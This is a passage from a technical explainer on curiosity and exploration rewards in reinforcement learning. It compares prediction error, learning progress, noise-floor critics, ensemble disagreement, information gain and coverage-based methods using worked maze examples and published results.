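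The imbalance grows over a long run. An ordinary room gives rewards of 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which always total less than 16, so the five ordinary rooms together give less than 80. Room 3 gives 80 in 16 visits. Adding the task reward may not be enough to draw an agent away from room 3. If the curiosity reward has a weight β of 0.1, each visit to room 3 is worth 0.5, so an agent whose trip to the prize takes the time of three such visits gives up 1.5 to gain 1.

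Whether the choice of features changes this outcome depends on how the wall flickers. If it flickers regardless of what the agent does, ICM's training does little to make its encoder record the pattern, and the reward in room 3 should sink like the others. If the pattern changes only when the agent touches a switch, the encoder needs to record it and the reward stays. With RND, the reward disappears if the wall cycles through a few patterns and persists if it never repeats one. A reward for the *fall* in the error would be 5 − 5 = 0 on every visit to room 3, whatever made the wall flicker.

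## Rewarding the reduction of uncertainty

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error, but he saw that this reward would draw the agent to randomness. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), published the same year, he proposed rewarding the *fall* in prediction error instead. Researchers now call the fall in error that results from training on new experience *learning progress*.

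### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber added a confidence module, which receives the same input as the predictive model and learns to predict the size of that model's error. The system trains both after each observation, and the reward is the resulting drop in the error the confidence module predicts. In his test, an agent moved around a world of 100 states that reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. With this reward, the model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random movement, the only comparison he made.

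In the six-room maze, the nth visit to an ordinary room lowers the error from $8/2^{n-1}$ to $8/2^n$, so the learning progress is

$$e(n) - e(n+1) = 8/2^{n}$$

or 4, 2, 1 and so on. In room 3, with the flickering wall, it is always 0. Suppose an agent enters rooms 1, 2 and 3 in turn and then, as before, always returns to the one that paid most on its last visit.

| Visit | Room | Error before training | Learning progress | Latest reward from rooms 1, 2, 3 |
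|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4, –, – |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4, 4, – |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The agent tries the flicker once and never goes back. Its coverage is still 3/6 because it compares only rooms it has entered. Rewarding the reduction of uncertainty helps when a random move takes the agent into room 4. After 13 visits, the latest reward from rooms 1 and 2 is 0.125 each, so the 4 it receives in room 4 is 32 times what it can expect elsewhere. It stays until that room is familiar too, whereas an agent rewarded for raw error left room 4 for the flicker after two visits. The curiosity reward also becomes small compared with the prize. With a weight β of 0.1, another visit to room 1 is now worth about 0.01, against 1 for reaching room 6.

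In practice, the fall is hard to measure. The simplest way is to compute the error on a transition, train the model on that transition, and compute the error again. But training on a random outcome moves the model's prediction towards that outcome, so the error on it falls even though there was nothing to learn. With the randomly switching lamp, for example, the model predicts 0.5, the lamp is on (1), and one training step moves the prediction a fifth of the way, to 0.6. The squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a reward of 0.09. If the lamp is off next time, the error falls from 0.36 to 0.23, and the agent gets another 0.13. If the prediction always moves a fifth of the way, the reward is 36% of the squared error on every step, whether or not the outcome is learnable, so it is just prediction error on a smaller scale. The false reward fades only if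 the training steps shrink as data accumulate.

### Learning what error to expect

Recent methods therefore train a network to predict what the error should be, then compare the actual error with that prediction, rather than relying on two measurements of a single observation.

*Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced in 2025, predicts the error that the model made in the recent past. It measures error on a logarithmic scale. If $f^{(\tau)}$ is the predictive model after its τ-th update and d is the number of values in an observation, the error at step t is

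$$\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)} = \log\left(\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert o_{t+1} - f^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t)\rVert^2\right)$$

and the reward is

$$r_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$$

where the *error model* g predicts the error that the previous version of f would have made. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm computes the current model's error on what the agent then observes.
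2. It stores the transition in a large buffer and the error in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the 3-D maze experiments.
3. It pays the difference between the error model's prediction and the actual error, or nothing while the queue is still filling up.
4. Every N steps, it trains the predictive model on the buffer and the error model on the queue. The queue holds only errors from before this update, so the error model always lags one version behind.

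For the lamp, the error model learns the previous version's average error, which is about the same as the current version's. The reward therefore fluctuates but averages about zero.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio between errors, so a fall from 8 to 4 earns log 2, about 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.08 to 0.04. An ordinary room in the maze whose error halves on each visit would therefore keep yielding 0.69 per visit until the error reached a floor. The reward for a first visit is less predictable, because the error model has no data on the room and must extrapolate from others. If the actual error is 8 and the model predicts 8, the reward is zero. If it predicts 5, the reward is log(5/8), or −0.47. LPM directly rewards an agent for returning to places that its model has begun to learn, and only indirectly for finding them.

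*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a different quantity. One training step changes the model's predictions everywhere, so the natural measure of its value is the improvement over everything the agent has visited so far. Write $e_{t'}(\theta)$ for the error of a model with parameters θ on the transition at step t′. The ideal reward at step t is then

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \le t} \left[ e_{t'}(\theta_t) - e_{t'}(\theta_{t+1}) \right]$$

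Computing this would mean running the model over the agent's entire history at every step. But the agent wants the total, and when the rewards are added up without discounting, most terms cancel. The error on an old transition after one update is also its error before the next, so each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[ e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1}) \right]$$

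Suppose an agent visits room 1 three times, and its error falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. After the first visit, the history holds one visit, whose error fell by 4. After the second, it holds two visits, whose errors each fell by 2. After the third, it holds three, whose errors each fell by 1. The total is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The shorter formula subtracts the final error of 1 from the error just before each visit, which gives 7 + 3 + 1 = 11.

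Each step contributes the model's error at that time minus its error on the same transition at the end of training. Nobody knows that final error in advance, so the method replaces it with the error of a fully trained model, which is the noise floor. In the maze this gives 8, 4 and 2 in an ordinary room and 0 in room 3. A network can get worse at old transitions as it learns new ones, and the paper's main argument for a cumulative reward is that rewards for single steps don't account for this. But a formula based on a fully trained final model doesn't account for it either, except by rewarding the agent for going back once the error has risen.

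The critic is a small network φ that estimates the noise floor during training:

1. The predictive model makes its prediction, and the algorithm records the error.
2. The model trains on the new observation.
3. The algorithm computes the model's error on the same observation again.
4. The critic trains to predict this second error from the state and action.
5. The reward is the first error minus the critic's prediction.

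The critic averages over many visits and over similar places, so one lucky or unlucky observation has little effect. Its task is also easier than the model's, since it only has to learn how hard a place is to predict. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data to correct itself. Overestimates are harder to avoid. In a place that the model has only begun to learn, the error after one training step is still far above the noise floor, so the critic's estimate is too high and the reward is too low where the model has most to learn.

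A third option is to let the predictive model estimate its own noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the model two outputs for each value in the next observation, a prediction $\hat o_j$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_j^2$. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(o_j - \hat o_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right]$$

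where D is the number of values and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. The training loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of that variance. In its simplest form, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. For the lamp, that is 0.25, which cancels the 0.25 of raw error.

The method's weakness is that its loss does not distinguish errors caused by randomness from errors caused by inexperience. A model that is wrong about a new room can also reduce its loss by predicting a large variance there, which removes the reward for novelty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not subtract the right amount and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

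The table shows the value each reward would have in the maze if its estimates were perfect. The LPM values use the mean squared error as the room's error.

| Reward | What it compares | Room 1, visits 1 to 3 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The current error with zero | 8, 4, 2 | 5 |
| One-step improvement | The error before and after one training step | 4, 2, 1 | 0 |
| LPM | The predicted earlier error with the current error, as logarithms | Depends on the error model, then 0.69, 0.69 | 0 |
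| Critic | The current error with a learned noise floor | 8, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Variance subtraction | The current error with the model's own variance estimate | 8, 4, 2 | 0 |

### A grid that is half noise

The experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* is useful for judging rewards because only the reward changes. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 30 × 30 grid, where each cell shows a pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern is fixed, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's patterns, so learning one helps with the next. In the right half, each cell shows a new random pattern on every visit. The predictive model predicts the current cell's pattern from its row and column. The test measures the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps, over five random seeds.

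Every method uses the same model and policy. The agent keeps a running average of the reward in each cell and moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest average, except that it moves at random 30% of the time. The random agent always moves at random.

| Reward | Final error (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of time in the learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | 0% |
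| RND on the observed pattern | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 59% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 43% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 53% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 71% |
| True noise floor (for reference) | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95% |

Agents rewarded for prediction error moved into the noisy half and stayed there, and their models ended up no better on the learnable cells than an untrained one. RND did almost as badly when its input was the pattern, because every pattern in the noisy half is new. When its input was the cell's position, it worked like a visit count that generalises and was the best method without a critic. The neural critic beat it by a modest but consistent margin, and even its worst run (1.98) was better than the best RND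 run (2.13). The critic brought the error below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, while RND on positions took 21,700 and one-step improvement took 34,400.

One-step improvement is the simplest form of Schmidhuber's idea, and it did worse than no reward at all. The lamp calculation suggests a reason, since a single training step also reduces the error on a random pattern. But random movement was unusually hard to beat in this environment. The agent starts one step from the learnable half and there are no walls, so a random walk soon crosses over and keeps returning. The 35,000 steps allow an average of 39 visits to each of the 900 cells. As the paper says, random movement would do much worse in a maze where reaching the learnable part takes a long, directed route. The result shows that one-step improvement can do harm when noise is plentiful and exploration is easy, but not that it is worse than random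 movement in general.

The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to time spent on noisy cells, but agents with this reward spent 59% of their late steps in the learnable half, more than the random agents, and still ended with more than twice the error. The lookup-table critic spent only 32% of its late steps there and had one of the lowest errors. So where the agents spent their time cannot fully explain the result. The model trained on one observation at a time, so the order of visits may also have mattered.

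The grid also makes the error from noise easy for the critic to estimate. The best prediction for a random binary pixel is 0.5, and every pattern of 200 pixels is the same distance from that prediction, √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. The error is therefore practically constant and the same in every noisy cell. The critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of the true value in only 400 steps. Natural noise varies more in strength over time and from place to place. Because the critic and the model both receive the exact position, the agent also never has to work out from its observations where it is in the grid. *Curiosity-Critic* tested the method only on this grid.

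### Disagreement and information gain

An algorithm can also train several predictive models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions differ, instead of estimating the noise and subtracting it. *Curiosity-Critic* credits this reward to Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019). If three models predict 1, 4 and 7 for a value in a room the agent has hardly seen, their average is 4 and the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. As data accumulate, the models converge on the same prediction and the reward disappears. This happens even if the outcome is random, because all the models end up predicting the average outcome. For the lamp, they all predict 0.5, which is wrong on every step, but the reward still disappears because they agree.

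*InDRiVE* (2025) uses the reward to pretrain a driving agent. Its predictive model compresses each observation into 1,024 numbers, and a set of small networks predicts the numbers for the next observation. The reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the 1,024 numbers. Running small networks on top of one shared model takes much less computation than training several complete models. The algorithm prevents the small networks from changing the shared model, so that their disagreement reflects missing data and not a shifting representation.

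Disagreement is closely related to *information gain*, the expected change in an agent's beliefs about how the world works after an observation. Schmidhuber (2010) reports that in 1995 he replaced the improvement in error with a measure of how far new data shift the agent's beliefs. The best-known neural version is Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME, 2016). *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes VIME as using a network whose weights are probability distributions. After each transition, VIME updates these distributions and rewards the agent for how much they changed.

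VIME can compute its reward only after the agent has made a move, so it cannot help the agent choose among moves in advance. The expected information gain can. With M models that each predict a probability distribution $p_m$ over the next state s′, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s,a) = H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(s' \mid s,a)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left[p_m(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, with one model for each possibility, the difference is the 0.31 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the coin comes up tails, both models must now predict a fair coin, so the expected gain from the next flip is zero.

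Caron and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, which does not hold for prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* shows that if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, its LPM reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and so is zero only when the gain is zero. The paper calls the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the result is only a lower bound, so the reward can be large when the gain is small.

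In their first experiment, Caron and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added noise to the car's movement, either constant or stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While a random policy collected data, the expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero.

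In their second experiment, the researchers varied the reward and the way the agent used it separately. Some agents added the information gain to the rewards in their recorded experience and trained with PPO. Others used the predictive models to simulate ten possible futures of 100 steps each and trained the policy on these simulations. With constant noise, the PPO agents had an average return of −1,000 after 1,000 steps, the same as agents that moved at random and the score of an agent that never gets out. The planning agents solved the task in 17 of 20 runs with constant noise and in 18 of 20 with varying noise. When the researchers kept the planning but replaced the information gain with the entropy of the predictions, which includes the noise, the agents succeeded in 10 of 20 runs with constant noise and 8 of 20 with varying noise.

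In a set of four point mazes, where the only task reward was at the goal, planning without the information-gain reward was not much better than the standard algorithm, and combining planning with that reward was clearly better than using either alone. Caron and colleagues also report that their planning agents outperformed PPO agents with VIME or ICM on a chain of 50 states. But the agents differed in both the reward and the planning, so the result provides little evidence about whether expected information gain is a better reward than VIME's.

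A reward that is immune to noise in theory can still fail in practice. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tested several rewards on an agent that learned its own representation of the environment. Information gain improved exploration when the environment was deterministic, but worked less well when walls and obstacles changed position at random. In that setting, the agent did better with a reward for *empowerment*, which favours states where its actions have the most influence on what happens next. Models trained on only a few samples of a random event may keep disagreeing about its average, so the reward for a noisy place would take many visits to disappear.

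### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward based on how well the model can account for an outcome afterwards. The paper gives the example of somebody who bets that a die will land on 6 and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but they can explain it once they know that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5. Someone who did not know the rules could not explain the loss even after seeing the die, and would learn something from another bet.

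The method adds a network, the generator, that looks at the state, the action and the outcome and produces a vector Z, which stands for the roll of the die. The predictive model then receives the state, the action and Z, and tries to reconstruct the outcome. The reward has two parts:

$$r = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{reconstruction error} + \text{dependence of } Z \text{ on the state and action}$$

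During training, the second part pushes Z to be independent of the state and the action, so that it carries only what nobody could have predicted from them. Otherwise, the generator could copy the whole outcome into Z, and the reconstruction would be perfect everywhere. In room 3 of the maze, Z would describe the latest flicker, and the model would only have to learn how the flicker appears on the wall. Once it had learned that, the reward would be zero even if no pattern ever repeated.

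Jarrett and colleagues added this mechanism to BYOL-Explore and compared the hindsight version with the original in a maze. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it and received no task reward. They measured how many of four markers, each behind a moving block, the agent reached. Without noise, both versions and RND reached all four. When the blocks moved at random, the original rarely got past the second marker, while RND and the hindsight version still explored the whole maze. With random pixels over a quarter of the frames, the original and RND both did worse. When the agent could trigger the pixels by doing nothing, the original did so endlessly and RND also did badly, but the hindsight version did as well as without noise. These results come from three seeds.

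Jarrett and colleagues also restored the repeated actions that the original Atari tests of BYOL-Explore had left out. With repeated actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress on Montezuma's Revenge almost immediately, while the version with hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without repeated actions, the two did equally well. The two agents differ only in their reward, so this comparison is fairly direct evidence that the change in reward caused the difference. The hindsight version also did better on most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, although that test used only one seed.

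### The cost of ignoring noise

In an environment without noise, the correct noise floor is zero everywhere, and plain prediction error already uses that value. Estimating the floor can't improve on it and may introduce error. Methods that resist noise should therefore do no better than simpler ones in such environments, and may do worse.

The experiments with LPM show both outcomes. The first used a 3-D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states that an agent can visit. Agents explored without a task reward and saw only images from their own viewpoint. The maze had three versions:

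- In the first, nothing was random.
- In the second, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step.
- In the third, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

LPM covered the most states in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs, averaged over ten seeds. Without noise, the best method was EDT (Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance), which rewards an agent for reaching states far from anything it has already seen in the same episode, and which covered 1,276 states. The paper says that LPM led in all environments, but this is true only of its average over the three versions, 1,347.6. That average implies that LPM covered about 1,269 states without noise, a negligible seven fewer than EDT. It also implies that LPM covered about 165 more states with a noisy wall than without one. Noise should not help a method that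 ignores it, so this gap may mostly reflect variation between runs, and small differences between methods should not count for much.

The harm was much greater in Mountain Car. The researchers divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited, over five seeds. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

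| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| ICM | 91% | 13% |
| EME (a distance-based novelty reward) | 89% | 32% |
| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Variance subtraction | 33% | 13% |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise and had the highest coverage with it, but without noise it ranked fifth of seven, and three of the methods ahead of it reached about 90%. Disagreement or ICM would therefore be a better choice in an environment known to have no noise. LPM's lead under noise is also uncertain, because it was only 6 percentage points ahead of disagreement and the standard deviation of its coverage across seeds was 15 points.

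The disagreement result also shows that an ensemble resists noise only partly, since it lost a third of its coverage. Some of that loss may be unrelated to curiosity, because a policy that had learned nothing about the additional control would set it above zero about half the time and waste those steps. Any agent would therefore cover less until it learned to leave the control alone. The comparison did not include an agent without a curiosity reward, so it can't show how much of each method's loss was due to the frozen car.

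In games, resisting noise seems to reduce performance less. LPM was the best method in four of six comparisons on Atari games. When idle actions triggered random photographs in Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9%, while the score of EME, the best method without noise, fell to zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, which is almost deterministic, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND. In a small grid world with deadly lava and no noise, it did about as well as ICM.

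How much variance subtraction hurts performance depends on the baseline. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that it nearly matched plain prediction error on pixels when there was no noise, and greatly outperformed it when an action triggered random images. But pixel error is a weak baseline, and without noise both RND and ICM did better. They also added the variance estimate to ICM's features and tested it on Bank Heist, a game with unpredictable events that can trap a curious agent. The player robs banks in a maze, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. The player also drops dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times.

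Plain ICM agents repeatedly left and re-entered the maze, dropping dynamite as they went. Their score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze they covered fell sharply. With variance subtraction, the agents covered more of the maze and scored less. If the researchers had measured exploration by game score, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the trapped ICM agents explored better.

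These environments are small, and most of their noise suits a learning-progress reward because random photographs, random binary pixels and static contain nothing to learn. A person's movement through a building is partly predictable, so a model may keep getting better at predicting it for a long time. An agent rewarded for learning progress could then spend most of its time watching people, even if its estimates of that progress were accurate. Bank Heist was the only one of these experiments with a trap that the researchers did not build themselves.

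## Whether maximising these rewards gives useful coverage

An agent can explore badly because its reward favours the wrong things or because its learning algorithm fails to maximise the reward. Experiments with trained agents do not separate these causes. In the test by Mahankali and colleagues, for example, the trained agent collected far less RND reward than an agent that moved at random. Viteri and colleagues isolate the effect of the intrinsic reward by assuming that the agent maximises it perfectly and working out what the agent then learns. Their environments are tiny and most of their results are proofs, so they show what a reward favours but not how a trained network would behave.

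### Comparing what two policies learn

Viteri and colleagues call each possible way the environment might respond to the agent's actions a *world*. The agent does not know which world it is in. Running a policy produces a record of actions and observations. One policy explores at least as well as another if a fixed recipe can turn a long enough record from the first into one with the same probabilities as the second's, to any desired accuracy, in every possible world. The recipe may use random numbers, but it may not depend on which world is the real one.

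The error of the best recipe is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{Q}\; d_{TV}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

where E(Q) is the distribution of the first record in world Q, T(Q) is the distribution of the record to reproduce, and G is the recipe. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome. The formula picks the best recipe and then tests it in the world where it does worst.

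Under this criterion, observing known randomness does not count as exploration. An agent that knows a lamp is on half the time can produce a convincing record of it by flipping a coin, so watching the lamp adds nothing to what the agent can reproduce. If the lamp's probability differs between worlds, flipping a coin no longer produces a convincing record, and watching the lamp counts as exploration.

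A policy is *strictly dominated* if we can reproduce its records from another policy's records, but not vice versa. Maximising a good exploration reward should never lead to a strictly dominated policy.

### The alarm and the display

A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. On the first step, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent is never told whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a random colour and a digit that the agent controls by pressing one of two play buttons. At every second step, in both modes, the agent can hear whether the alarm rings. Before it starts, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at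 the second, and so on.

Playing is strictly dominated by inspecting. Anyone with the inspecting agent's record can reproduce the playing agent's by copying the alarm observations and generating the display with coin flips, because the display follows the same rule in every world. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, the playing agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any method that uses this record must therefore predict a ring with the same probability in both worlds, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Guessing with a coin flip achieves this minimum error of 1/2.

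Three of the four rewards in the table nevertheless favour playing.

| Reward | If the agent inspects | If the agent plays | Best choice | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 64 steps | At most 16.6 | At least 19.5 | Play | Any fixed length of 64 steps or more |
| Surprise, at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit | Play | Any discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Empowerment, at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit | Play | Any such discount factor, or the long-run average |
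| Information gain, at the first step | 1 bit | 0 bits | Inspect | Any such discount factor, or any fixed length |

The count bonus shrinks each time an observation recurs. An inspecting agent sees a dark display or hears silence at almost every step, and both count as the same observation. Apart from the first answer and a single ring, it observes nothing new. An agent that plays also keeps seeing coloured digits, so it spreads its visits over more observations and earns a larger bonus for each.

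Surprise, the negative logarithm of the forecast probability, is one bit for every random colour, as it was for the randomly switching lamp. A more patient agent does no better, because the result holds however close the discount factor is to 1.

Empowerment rewards an agent for having influence, and being able to choose between the two digits gives it one bit of empowerment. The buttons do nothing once the display is off, so the agent leaves it on and does not find out about the alarm.

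Information gain gives no reward for colours or digits. The first answer gives a reward of one bit, because ringing and never ringing are equally likely. Both agents would eventually collect the same total of two bits, which is their initial uncertainty about the alarm. The inspecting agent collects more of it early, so discounting favours inspecting. Without discounting, the reward favours neither choice.

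How much the playing agent has lost depends on whether rare worlds matter. After ten silent checks, it gives a later alarm a probability of about 0.1%. It soon knows almost as much as the inspecting agent by the usual measure of average uncertainty, but the criterion uses the worst case, and there is always some late alarm that the playing agent has not ruled out.

Other rewards cause losses that do not fade even on average. In the earlier three-state example, an agent that maximises state entropy stays in a random state. A second example uses the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards varied actions and varied next states. The agent can read an unknown bit, which leads to one place, or take a random action, which leads to either of two others. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. In a similar example,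 agents that maximise the DIAYN objective read the bit at most half the time.

### Four bits at once or three in stages

Rewarding changes in belief is safer, but how the reward measures the change matters. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals the first three, one per step, and never reveals the fourth. The first action is better because it reveals everything the second does and the fourth bit as well.

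Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for the change from old to new beliefs. Information gain measures the change in bits. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds, the absolute reward adds up the absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages, undiscounted |
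|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.06 + 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 0.59 + 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Under the absolute reward, learning everything at once raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16, and lowers each of the other fifteen by 1/16, which adds another 15/16, for a total change of 15/8. Learning a single bit rules out half the worlds. Those worlds lose a combined probability of 1/2 and the remaining worlds gain 1/2, for a total change of 1. Each further bit also produces a total change of 1.

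The absolute and Hellinger rewards are each at most 2 per update, so an agent can earn more by splitting its learning into several updates. Viteri and colleagues show that both rewards favour the three bits for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards, although both favour inspection in the alarm example. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid the problem because the reward at each step is the expected change in a fixed score of the agent's beliefs. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as in the sum behind *Curiosity-Critic*, and only the first and last remain. The absolute and Hellinger totals depend on the length of the path as well as on where it ends.

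### What the theorem guarantees

This cancellation underlies a general result proved by Viteri and colleagues. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a nonzero probability. Then a policy that explores strictly better than another has a strictly higher undiscounted total information gain. If the records from some available policy are enough to reproduce those of every other policy, the policies that maximise the total are exactly the ones with this property. The theorem also covers the Brier reward and any other reward whose total is the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. It holds even if the agent can never find out which world it is in.

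The proof requires the worlds' prior probabilities to have a positive minimum. If a recipe's average error over 16 equally likely worlds is 0.001, its error in any one of them is at most 0.016. With infinitely many worlds, there is no positive minimum, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in an unlikely world is large. This is why total information gain ties in the alarm example.

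The guarantee extends to some infinite sets of worlds. The main condition is that the set is *compact*, which means roughly that a sequence of worlds in the set cannot approach a limit outside it. The alarm worlds violate this condition because, as the delay grows, they approach a world outside the set in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring, but it never does.

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that works for any set of worlds and rates policies directly by how well their records reproduce those of other policies. But they also prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy, even with only two worlds, because that algorithm could decide whether any given computer program halts.

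They therefore tested simpler versions on 22 small problems with four or eight worlds. For each reward, they computed the best three-step policy without learning, then measured how badly that policy's record reproduced the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average reproduction error beat the Brier reward on 18 problems, tied on two and lost on two. But minimising the largest error, while keeping the Brier reward at least as high as the first method's, beat the first method on 15 of the 22.

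A further test counted the problems on which each method could reproduce six reference records with an error of at most 0.02. The ranking of the direct methods and the Brier reward reversed between four and five steps.

| Method | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reproduction error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Average reproduction error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Brier | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
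| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

The researchers designed these comparisons after they had seen the problems, and on an earlier benchmark of ten problems, a version of the direct score lost to the Brier reward on five and beat it on none. The experiments therefore do not establish that the direct scores are better in practice. The count bonus performed close to random actions at five steps, which fits its failure in the alarm example.

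### Policies that keep covering

Many researchers judge exploration by coverage, but the coverage an agent reaches during training can differ greatly from that of its final policy. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, describe how this happens with RND. Once RND's predictor has learned a region, the policy moves on, but the predictor may later forget the region, so the reward there rises again. The agent sees almost everything over the course of training, but at any given moment its policy concentrates on one area.

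This is harmless if the agent can reuse its stored experience once it has a task. It matters when the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, because the stored data then don't show which places were valuable, and the policy itself must find the goal.

Their method, ROVER, optimises the coverage of the policy directly. If d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s, then in a small environment ROVER minimises

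$$J = \sum_s d(s)^2$$

which is the probability that two states drawn at random from the policy's visits are the same. A policy that spreads its time evenly over rooms 1 to 4 of the six-room maze has a J of 0.25. If it spends 5/8 of its time in room 1 and 1/8 in each of the other three, J is 0.44. The lowest possible value for six rooms is 0.17. In larger environments, ROVER learns features of the observations and treats states with similar features as partly the same.

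To compute d, ROVER fits a model of how actions change the state and works out where a policy would spend its time. Where it has no data, the model predicts nothing, and the formula does not penalise this. Without a correction, the policy moves towards unfamiliar regions and abandons familiar ones. ROVER therefore sends the unexplained part of each prediction to an imaginary "sink" state with an adjustable penalty. A low penalty makes the policy expand quickly, and a high one keeps it close to familiar regions. With the model fitted only to the latest batch of data, the version without a sink went back and forth between the first few rooms, while the version with one kept covering its earlier rooms as it expanded.

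In small grid mazes, ROVER reached full coverage in fewer steps than the other methods, and its final policy could then cover the maze again in about a tenth of the steps. A second test used a U-shaped maze in which the agent pushes a ball. Each method trained for 250,000 steps without a task reward, using either images or the ball's position and velocity as input. The table shows the share of floor cells that 50 runs of the final policy reached, as the mean and standard deviation over nine training runs.

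| Method | From pixels | From states |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81% ± 6 | 83% ± 5 |
| Random policy | 76% ± 12 | 76% ± 12 |
| ICM-APT (distances between observations) | 65% ± 28 | 65% ± 12 |
| SMM (learned density of visits) | 25% ± 14 | 60% ± 19 |
| RND | 24% ± 12 | 48% ± 18 |
| CIC (learned skills) | 20% ± 11 | 82% ± 7 |
| MAXENT (the 2018 state-entropy algorithm) | 17% ± 12 | 20% ± 12 |

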